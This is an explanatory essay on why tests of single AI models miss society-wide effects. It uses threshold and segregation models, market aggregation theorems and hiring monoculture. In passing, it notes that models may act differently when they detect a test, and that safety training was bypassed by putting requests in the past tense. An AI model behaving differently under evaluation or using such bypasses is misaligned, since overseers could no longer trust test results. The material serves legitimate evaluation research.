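# Why evaluations of single AI models cannot predict population-level societal effects

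## What evaluations of AI models measure, and what counts as a societal effect

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to turn an input, usually text, into an output, such as an answer, an image, a piece of code or a series of actions on a computer. Before a company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside testers evaluate it. Most of these tests are single-model evaluations, meaning that testers examine one model's outputs or actions apart from the population that will use it. But many of the effects that worry governments are changes across a society, in prices, employment, the variety of ideas in circulation or what the public believes. They arise when people, firms and many running copies of a few models act on one another. The leading systems already have at least 700 million weekly users, according to *International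 AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### From a test item to a release decision

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "evaluation" to mean either a set of model inputs together with a metric, or the application of a method such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Inputs plus a metric make a benchmark. Testers send the model prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, collect the outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, apply a scoring rule $s$ (say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) and report the average, $S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,y_i)$. The formula does not include who asked, what they did with the answer, or how many other people received the same one. Most benchmarks for generative AI also treat each prompt and response as a separate event (Schwartz,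 Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025, *Reality Check*), so they do not measure how a conversation develops.

A benchmark can also measure something narrower than the harm it is used to assess. Winogender and Winobias began as tests of coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly reuse them to measure social bias, because the answers show how strongly a model ties occupations to a gender. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) found that 23% of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms it collected measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. A good score on such a test is rather weak evidence about whether a hiring tool will treat older or disabled applicants fairly, because the test covers only pronouns and job titles.

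Evaluators distinguish capability, what a model can do, from disposition (often called "propensity"), what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives typical examples of tests for each. A capability test checks whether a model can help with a cyber intrusion, and a disposition test checks how often it deceives, shows bias or flatters the user's opinions. A model's dispositions can change with little change in its measured capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Dispositions are also harder to test, because models have become better at distinguishing a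 test from real use and may behave differently in the two.

Companies use evaluation results mainly to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company will manage risk as its models improve, and they typically specify which safeguards it will add once a model crosses a capability threshold. That year, several developers released models with extra protections after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

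Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (Center for Security and Emerging Technology [CSET], 2025). A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Providers who sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They test for each with methods such as benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies (which compare what people achieve with and without the model), and they release the model only if every risk falls within limits they set beforehand.

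Benchmarks and red teaming examine a model, and uplift studies examine a person using one, but no test on that list covers a market or a public. The Code deals with society through scenarios rather than measurements, since providers must describe and model how a risk could unfold after release. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model, have had a similar focus. Rauh and colleagues searched the cards of the major models up to late 2023 and found that release announcements mainly reported capability evaluations.

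### Three population-level effects

A population-level effect is a change in a property of a group, a market or a society. For three cases, the table shows what a tester could measure on the model and what someone would have to measure in the world.

| | The model alone | A person or firm using it | The population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring market | How often the model rejects qualified applicants | Whether recruiters follow its ranking | Share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects |
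| Public opinion | Whether its answers lean to one side | How far a conversation moves one reader's view | Spread of views across the public, and its change over time |
| Employment | Which work tasks it completes | How much time one worker saves | Number of people in work, and their wages, by age and occupation |

The entries in the right-hand column cannot be calculated by multiplying those in the left. Suppose two employers each use a screening model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. The share of qualified applicants whom both reject may be anything from 0%, if the models never wrongly reject the same person, to 10%, if they always do. The models' test scores are the same in either case. A similar problem arises with public opinion. A model that pushes every reader slightly in one direction shifts the average view, while a model that flatters each reader's existing view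 may leave the average unchanged but harden the differences between readers. A study that reports only how far the typical reader moved could give the same figure for both models.

Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in early data, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages considerably. More tests of what models can do would settle only part of this disagreement, because the rest concerns how firms and workers will respond.

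Not every society-wide number is so awkward. Platform data indicate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, and with some 700 million users that comes to about 490,000 people. Multiplication is enough here, because the aim is only a head count, and a head count is a sum. (It counts users in distress, and not people whom a chatbot made ill; Bengio and colleagues see no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular condition.)

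### Three layers, unevenly tested

Weidinger and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, proposed the framework that most helps in sorting these measurements. It has three layers, each of which takes in more of the surroundings: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, a tester asks how often a model produces false statements. Whether anybody believes them depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application labels its content as synthetic, and that takes a study of human interaction. Whether public knowledge or trust in shared media then suffers depends on norms of sharing and on institutions that check facts, which belong to the systemic layer. (The name "capability layer" is a little misleading, since it also holds tests of disposition, such as how often a model reproduces stereotypes.)

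The reasoning comes from safety engineering. An older approach assessed how each component of an industrial process could fail and treated the sum of those assessments as the safety of the whole. It was developed for hazardous materials in constrained settings. It works poorly where software and people interact freely, because their interactions can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Weidinger and colleagues do not rank or order the layers, and they allow for feedback between them. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data influence what a model does.

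Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, surveyed the evaluations that existed as of October 2023 and reported that 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh and colleagues extended the search to December 2023, covering more than 200 evaluations, and found the same pattern, which they called the context gap. They say the gap exists because machine-learning researchers know and like automated benchmarks, and because outsiders can query a company's model through a public interface but cannot inspect its training data or filters.

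These figures are now dated, and later papers describe the field without counting evaluations. *Safe for Whom?*, from the end of 2025, still describes most safety evaluations as context-agnostic, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current practice as static benchmarks on isolated outputs. The general pattern has probably held, but 5.3% is not a current figure. It also never measured what evaluations are possible, because the reviewers included only those already applied to a generative AI system. This excluded the methods that economists and epidemiologists use on other subjects.

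Schwartz and colleagues instead classify effects by their distance from a system's output. First-order effects are the immediate outputs, second-order effects are longer-term consequences of the system's use, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Benchmarks measure first-order effects, such as how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Studying how productivity gains will transform categories of employment requires programme evaluation, which social scientists use to study a policy after it takes effect. The scheme is useful, but its second order mixes effects on individuals with effects on populations, which need separating here. If one worker loses a skill by relying on a chatbot, that is a second-order effect, but a population-level effect requires a change in the group.

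### The evaluation gap and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They give several reasons. Many benchmarks mismeasure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Scores are also a poor guide to how models behave with real users. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

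The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model behaves in the laboratory and how it behaves in use. Even if testers closed this gap and could predict exactly how the model would respond to every user, they would not know what share of job applicants every employer rejects, because that depends on which models the other employers bought. The evaluation gap is therefore separate from the gap between individual and collective results, and progress on one may leave the other unchanged.

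Recent proposals mostly improve evaluations by testing the model in use rather than the model alone. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is based on the observation that models with comparable capability scores can behave differently and produce different outcomes for people. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output varies with modality and web search access, and warns that the US government's draft guidelines for benchmark evaluation will miss such differences if testers rely on programming interfaces and focus narrowly on accuracy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* would score what a person and a model can accomplish together. Bengio and colleagues are much more cautious about aggregate effects. They consider whether small losses of individual autonomy could add up and cross a threshold for society, but call this possibility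 highly speculative and say that empirical methods to detect or measure such effects are lacking.

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act therefore defines the harm at the level of society but attributes it to the capabilities of one class of model. It makes the provider, the company or body that develops the model and puts it on the market, responsible for evaluating the model.

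Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks differently from the EU AI Act, as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. If most employers in a city screen applicants with the same highly capable model, an applicant may be rejected by all of them. This harm fits Bengio and colleagues' definition because it results from how many employers use the model. Whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, as the Act requires, is arguable, since an older model used as widely could do the same damage. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible and uncertain category, rather than resolving it.

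The provider has the model and the money, so it makes sense to place the duty there. But Weidinger and Isaac think developers are best placed to test capabilities, application developers and designated public authorities to study human interaction, and broader public stakeholders to assess effects on society and the economy. A provider can study its own customers but has little access to its rivals' customers, whose choices matter just as much to the applicant in the example.

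### What "cannot predict" may mean

The claim that single-model evaluations cannot predict population-level effects is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

The test may lack information that the prediction needs. For example, the two employers' error rates do not determine how often both models reject the same applicant, and neither would further testing of either model alone. Two populations with identical test results can have different outcomes whenever the aggregation conditions fail, for instance because people influence one another or because models make errors on the same cases. This possibility makes the claim more than the near-truism that no examination of a part describes the whole. The remedy is a different measurement, which here means running both screening models on the same applicants.

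Another possibility is that the information exists but nobody has combined it. An AI developer knows which tasks its model completes and how customers use it, firms know what work their staff do, and statistical offices know who is employed and at what wage. Developers keep much of their information proprietary, and Schwartz and colleagues describe a fragmented field with no common infrastructure for measuring second-order effects. If this is the main obstacle, the limitation is a current one, and single-model evaluations would be a good input to a forecast that also used other data.

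Finally, the outcome may be unpredictable even for somebody with full information. If people tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, a few chance conversations early on could lead two identical populations to opposite majorities. Neither better tests nor pooled data would help predict which majority forms. A forecaster could still give a useful probability for each, and monitoring after release could then show which one formed. To support the claim that an outcome is unpredictable in this way, a researcher would have to start the same population several times from the same conditions and observe different results. This is impossible with a country but feasible with simulated populations and groups of AI agents.

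## Why individual behaviour does not determine collective outcomes

The argument that testing one model leaves out information needed to forecast social effects is not specific to AI. Sociologists and economists worked out most of it for people in the 1970s. Its central idea is the response function, which gives the probability that an agent will take each possible action depending on its surroundings, including what others do.

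1. A collective outcome depends on the agents' response functions, on who is present, who meets whom, the rules they act under, the starting state, and chance.
2. A single-model evaluation samples one response function at a few points.
3. Two populations can agree at all the sampled points and still differ in something else that changes the outcome.
4. So two societies can use models with the same score and end up in different states, and nobody can tell from the score alone which state to expect.

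The outcome is $Y=G(f_1,\dots,f_n;W,R,x_0,\varepsilon)$, where $f_i$ is the response function of participant $i$, $W$ describes who meets whom, $R$ is the set of rules, $x_0$ is the starting state and $\varepsilon$ is chance. A tester learns the values of one $f_i$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_k$.

The third premise needs the most defence, because two populations can differ in ways that don't affect the outcome. For some outcomes the differences hardly matter, and evaluators can then predict the collective outcome by adding up individual scores.

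### Granovetter's two crowds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already acted. His main example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is a riot. A person's threshold is the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. A crowd of 100 might have one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

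If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

The average threshold is 49.50 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other. Suppose a tester took each person aside and observed whether they would riot alone. In both crowds exactly one person in 100 would, so the tester would report a riot rate of 1% for each. That forecast is right for the crowd with the gap and wrong by 99 people for the other. The tester's observations were accurate, but they covered only how each person acts when nobody else is rioting. Much early research on language models had a similar limitation. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that researchers studied models only in isolation or with human users,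 and that studies of groups of AI agents have multiplied more recently.

In Granovetter's model, $r(t)$ is the share of the crowd rioting at time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose thresholds are $x$ or lower. Then $r(t+1)=F[r(t)]$, and the riot stops growing at the first point where $F(r)=r$.

Because evenly spaced thresholds may look contrived, Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. As he spreads the thresholds out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. One crowd can therefore end with about six rioters and another with nearly 100, even though their thresholds have the same average and almost the same spread.

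Whether a crowd riots depends partly on who happens to be in it. Suppose 1% of a city's people have each threshold for joining a riot, from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same city and everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

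Collective outcomes also depend on who knows whom. A person with a threshold of 50% stays out of a riot when 48 of the 100 people in the crowd are rioting. But if he has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships disrupt some collective outcomes much more than others. When Granovetter's group simulated friendships in the evenly spaced crowd, the most common result for most settings was a single rioter instead of 100. In the crowd with the gap, friendships made little difference, and the number of rioters rarely exceeded five or ten.

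All this assumes that people apply their thresholds without error. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption by making each person's probability of rioting rise smoothly around the threshold, so that people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They also let rioters drop out. They then drew 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds at Granovetter's critical spread. Without errors, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed to spread in the rest. With errors, participation reached 100% within about 25 time steps, because someone eventually rioted before their threshold was reached and so brought the number of rioters up to the next person's threshold.

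A little unreliability in individuals thus made the crowd more predictable. The effect was weak in groups of 10, which stayed hard to predict, and stronger in crowds of 1,000. This is evidence against the view that large populations must be harder to predict than their members. But a tester could easily dismiss an individual error rate of 3% as noise, and here it raised average participation from about a quarter of the crowd to everyone.

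Both papers report calculations and simulations, and neither tests the model on real riots. They show that the third premise can be true of populations that look quite ordinary, but not how often it is true of real ones.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The riot's outcome resembles what some participants wanted, but the economist Thomas Schelling found a case in which the collective outcome may match nobody's preference. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), he placed counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and its neighbourhood is the eight squares around it.

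A counter is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. Discontented counters move one at a time, each to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Each move changes the mix of counters in both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it enters, so some counters that were content become discontented and have to move in turn. The process ends when every counter is content.

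At the start, 43 of the 138 counters were discontented, and the average counter had about as many neighbours of its own kind as of the other. When the moving stopped in one run, about four-fifths of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind, and the share of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from about 10% to about 40%.

No counter needed more than half of its neighbours to be of its own kind. If we ignore the empty squares, a regular alternation of the two kinds would have met this requirement for every counter, and none would have moved. The same preferences can therefore lead to thorough mixing or marked separation, depending on where the counters start.

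Schelling ran the same starting board again, moving the counters in a different order. This time the average neighbourhood, including the counter itself, was 90% of one kind, and two-thirds of the counters had no neighbour of the other kind. He concluded that the exact pattern depends very much on the order of moves, but its general character does not. So a forecaster could predict that the two kinds would separate, but not where on the board each would end up.

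Better information about preferences would also help. When the rule requires about a third of a counter's neighbours to be like it, counters end up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When the rule requires half, the ratio is above four. Most of this increase happens as the requirement rises from 35% to 50%, so a survey that recorded only whether people "prefer some neighbours like themselves" would leave out how many they want, which strongly affects the outcome.

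Inferring individual motives from a collective pattern is no safer than predicting the pattern from the motives. Schelling tried a rule under which each counter needed at least three neighbours of its own kind, however many of the other kind were nearby. The counters separated about as much as they had when half their neighbours had to be of their own kind.

Schelling's model is a poor account of how American cities became segregated. In his notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls it extremely beautiful but says that it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it. Schelling himself set aside organised discrimination and sorting by income, and allowed that individual choice might rank third in importance behind them. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce separation, but not that they did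 so in a real city such as Chicago.

### Rational consumers and many particles

Aggregation is difficult even in markets, where people may never meet and respond only to prices, whereas Schelling's counters react directly to their neighbours. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that even if every consumer behaves rationally, the market as a whole need have very little of the orderly behaviour economists had hoped for.

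Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they have. In an economy where people only trade what they already own, and each person is rational in the economist's sense, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change, it stays the same if all prices double, and the value of everything people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. According to the theorem, these are the only restrictions, leaving aside prices close to zero. For any function with these properties, there is an economy of rational consumers, with at least as many consumers as goods, whose total excess demand is that function. Quah, an Oxford economist, writes that beyond continuity and the balance of values, "little can be said". In such an economy, demand for a good may rise when its price rises, and several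 different sets of prices may balance supply and demand.

According to the history *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012), the work grew out of an older question about which demand functions a rational person could have. The theorems address the same question for a whole market. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the answer holds even when all consumers have identical preferences, provided that their incomes differ.

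Many macroeconomic models treat all consumers as one "representative" individual. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argued that this practice is unjustified and that its conclusions are usually misleading.

The theorem shows that an economy with strange market demand can exist, but not whether real economies are like that. An economist who knew each consumer's complete demand function could still calculate the market's demand exactly by adding them up at any set of prices. But knowing only that every consumer is rational does not justify concluding that the market behaves like a rational consumer. Similarly, certifying that every AI model in a market has some desirable general property, such as consistency, would not establish that the market has it.

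The physicist Philip Anderson made a broader case in his 1972 *Science* essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the world from them, because large collections of particles have properties that require new concepts. His main mechanism is broken symmetry, in which a large system settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that flips inside out billions of times a second, so over time it spends as long in one orientation as in the other. A much larger molecule, such as a sugar, stays left- or right-handed, although the laws are the same for both forms.

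Schelling's board is somewhat similar to the physics examples in Anderson's essay. Its rules favour neither kind of counter in any corner, yet each corner ends up filled with one kind. But Anderson's examples prove nothing about societies. Forecasters can also take some encouragement from the essay, since Anderson thought that each level of complexity has regularities that scientists can study directly. For example, they can measure how a crystal bends without calculating the motion of its electrons.

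### When individual scores do add up

Suppose a retailer uses a model to translate a million short product notices, each for a different customer. Testers check 2,000 notices drawn at random from the same stream and find serious errors in 40, or 2%. The forecast for the whole job is $1{,}000{,}000\times0.02=20{,}000$ notices with serious errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 14,000 to 26,000, and a larger test would narrow it.

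This prediction about a population, based on a test of one model, works because four aggregation conditions hold.

Tests of individual cases can predict the collective result when the cases do not interact. If a model translates each customer notice without seeing the others, and no customer's reading affects another's, the error rate in the test is also the error rate in use. In Granovetter's model of a riot, each person's decision to join depends on how many others have joined, so the rate at which people riot alone is a poor predictor of the rate at which they riot together.

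Errors must also be independent, so that one wrong notice does not make another more likely. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}=\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=140$, and the retailer can expect a total very near 20,000. If every pair of errors instead has a small correlation $\rho$, perhaps because the same technical terms recur, the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{np(1-p)[1+(n-1)\rho]}$. With $\rho=0.01$, it is about 14,000. The expected total is still 20,000, but the total on any one occasion could be almost anything from a few hundred to 50,000.

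The third condition is that the population stays stable, with notices and customers like those in the test. If a good result leads the retailer to start translating medicine leaflets, the 2% no longer applies.

Finally, the outcome must be linear, meaning that each error adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other errors. Compensation of £5 per error is linear, but a rule that the regulator closes the shop after 20,500 errors is not. If errors are independent, 20,500 is more than three standard deviations above the expected total, so closure is very unlikely. With the small correlation, it is only a small fraction of one standard deviation above, so closure is a real risk. Jackson and Yariv show a similar restriction in economics in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, where a single agent can inherit the structure of a whole population's preferences only if individual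 utility is linear in what people receive.

Different forecasts depend on different conditions. A forecast of the average total can still be accurate when errors are correlated, but a forecast of the worst case cannot. When all the conditions hold, individual behaviour can simply be added up, but prediction is possible without them. Granovetter's people interact all the time, and he still predicts exactly what they will do. To do this he needs the thresholds of the entire crowd and an equation for how they combine, while the retailer needs only an average and a multiplication.

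### Would complete knowledge of the parts be enough?

Granovetter's success suggests the objection that the outcome would follow if a researcher knew every agent's complete response function and the rules of interaction. On this view, the collective level is not special, and current tests are merely incomplete.

This is largely right as a claim about what determines the outcome. None of the cases above involves a force that exists only in groups. Granovetter could compute the final number of rioters step by step from the thresholds, a table of who knows whom and the weight each person gives to friends. Where agents act with some randomness, the same information gives a probability for each outcome.

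Even if this objection is correct, present tests cannot predict collective outcomes. Prediction would require complete response functions, and testers have measured only a few points on them. It would also require the rules of interaction, the starting state and a list of who is present, which are facts about a society that cannot be learned by examining a model.

Better tests of single models could supply part of the missing information. A tester could tell a model that 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 of 100 other agents have taken some action, and record how often the model does the same. This is still a test of one model, but it would distinguish Granovetter's two crowds if the tester applied it to every member and raised the number one agent at a time. Researchers who run experiments with populations of AI agents can then check whether these results predict what the group does.

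No evaluation can test an agent's behaviour completely, because what an agent does may depend on everything that has happened to it. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe a group of AI agents as a system in which each agent's internal state depends on what it has just received from the others, and what they send depends on their own states. Ten partners who each make ten yes-or-no choices can produce $2^{100}$ different histories, far more than anyone could test. A short summary of the history may be enough to predict what the agent does. Granovetter assumes that only the number of rioters matters, which leaves 101 cases in a crowd of 100. Experiments have to show whether such a simple summary works for language models. Response functions may also change after the tester has measured them. Economists know this problem from the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their rules of behaviour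 when policy changes.

A forecaster needs more precise measurements when the population is close to the jump in rioting. In the crowds with an average threshold of 25, almost nobody riots when the standard deviation is 6, and almost everybody does when it is 20. A researcher could tell these two cases apart by measuring a few dozen people drawn at random from a large population. Telling 12.0 from 12.4, which are on either side of the jump, would require measuring about 7,000 people, and chance differences in who turned up could still reverse the result.

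## Shared errors when many institutions use similar models

The retailer with a million notices to translate could predict its total errors only if one error did not make another more likely. When many institutions use the same model, or different models that make similar errors, one error can make others more likely across a whole market. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Similar models might also narrow the range of ideas in writing and science, or bring rival sellers' prices closer together. Hiring and lending are simpler to analyse because each decision can be counted as right or wrong.

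### The same error rate with a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 lenders each assess the same creditworthy applicant, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The variance of one decision, scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right, is $s^2=0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two lenders' errors. The formula for the retailer's correlated errors, restated for a share instead of a total, then gives the variance of the share of $N$ lenders who are wrong:

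$$\mathrm{Var}=s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

| Correlation between two lenders' errors | Average share wrong | Standard deviation of that share | Number of independent lenders with the same spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.7 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 2.3 percentage points | 91 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 12 percentage points | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 22 percentage points | 1 |

If 1,000 lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants and their errors are uncorrelated, every creditworthy applicant gets about 50 refusals and can borrow from the other 950 lenders. If their errors are perfectly correlated, 5% of these applicants can't borrow anywhere and the rest are never refused.

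Adding lenders does little to reduce the spread once errors are correlated. The second term in the brackets shrinks as $N$ grows, but the first stays constant, so at $r=0.3$ the spread would be almost the same with a million lenders as with a thousand.

The formula also applies to a judgement that all the lenders make on the same day, such as how to value a certain kind of mortgage. At $r=0.3$, there are few errors on most days but hundreds on occasional days. This matters if the financial system can absorb 50 bad valuations but not 500.

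### A more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of hires

So far only the spread has changed. In some markets, a shared algorithm can also make the average worse, even though it is more accurate than what it replaces.

Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm's recruiters rank the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%, and they make their mistakes independently of the other firm's recruiters. An algorithm on the market ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

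If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, so there is an 80% chance that one of them gets the good applicant, who is missed only if the algorithm ranks that person last. If both rely on their recruiters, the firm that goes first hires the good applicant 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the two weak applicants, and the second firm's recruiters prefer the good applicant to the remaining weak one 65% of the time (the 50% ranked first, plus half of the 30% ranked second). The chance that one of the firms hires the good applicant is then $0.5+0.5\times0.65=82.5\%$.

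Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of getting the good applicant with the algorithm and 38% with recruiters. If the rival uses recruiters, the chances are 47.5% and about 41%. So both firms adopt the algorithm, and each firm's chance falls from about 41% to 40%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that in a wide range of cases, two competing firms can both end up worse off when they replace their recruiters with the same, more accurate algorithm. The proof assumes that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.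 Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever its rival did, even though both firms would do better if they both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower.

The harm comes only from algorithms that are somewhat better than the recruiters. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the good applicant last less than 17.5% of the time would improve total hiring.

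The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also mostly small. In one case, with three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, total quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which bounds the loss in a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

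The gap may be wider in markets with many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, give each applicant a true value $v$, which firms see only with some random error $X$. If all firms share one algorithm, they share one error, and an applicant gets a job when $v+X$ clears a cutoff. If $m$ firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one favourable judgement, so what counts is $v+\max(X_1,\dots,X_m)$. With many firms, nearly everybody gets a lucky draw of about the same size, and the order of the best estimates follows the order of the true values. The market as a whole then picks the best applicants, although every firm in it judges badly. A shared algorithm gets no such correction, however many firms use it. (The result needs errors without very large outliers. It also needs applicants to apply to similar numbers of firms, since those who apply to more get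 more draws.)

An employer choosing between the algorithm and its recruiters would normally compare their accuracy, and in the example the algorithm is more accurate. That comparison is correct for the employer, but it doesn't measure what happens when the rival also chooses the algorithm.

### How alike the errors of current models are

These are theorems about models that share an algorithm outright. Firms that buy from different developers might hope to avoid the problem.

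In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. For every pair, they took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with a third if models guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

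Sharing wrong answers more often than chance is weak evidence that models are unusually alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would also share wrong answers more often than chance. Comparing pairs of models with pairs of people would be a better test.

Models from the same developer agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On the Helm questions, agreement rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model, and by only 2 points for a common developer. On the HuggingFace questions, a common developer mattered more than accuracy. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm that used one to check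 the other would have learned very little. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

The $r$ in the formula concerns whether two models go wrong on the same case, which is not quite the same as agreement on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring it in a test with résumés. They had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, scored a quarter of the pairings by hand, and measured how far each model's ratings differed from the hand scores. For a typical pair of models from different developers, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates shared error, since anything odd about a hand score affects the differences for both models.

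The leaderboard analysis required almost no new testing because it used answers from evaluations of single models. Every model on a leaderboard faces the same questions, so anyone with the individual answers, rather than just each model's average score, can calculate how often two models fail together. Researchers can therefore recover part of what single-model evaluations leave out, provided that testers publish results question by question. However, no benchmark records which institutions use which models.

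Shared training data are one explanation for shared errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the probability that all $k$ models fail the same person, which pairwise correlations alone do not determine. If the models learn from separate data and each would fail that person with probability $q$, the probability that all of them do is $q^k$. With $q=20\%$ and five models, that is about 0.03%.

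Suppose a group of qualified applicants, 0.1% of the total, looks unlike the rest, and all five firms train on the same 1,000 records. The chance that the records contain nobody from the group is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. With 5,000 records, it falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, the data contain no evidence that these people are qualified, and all five models may reject them. Doing so would lower each model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which a tester would hardly notice.

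Cohen and colleagues also ask whether firms can avoid the problem without more data by training several models on the same records with different random settings. This helps people whose rejection depends on chance events during training, but not people who are missing from the records.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

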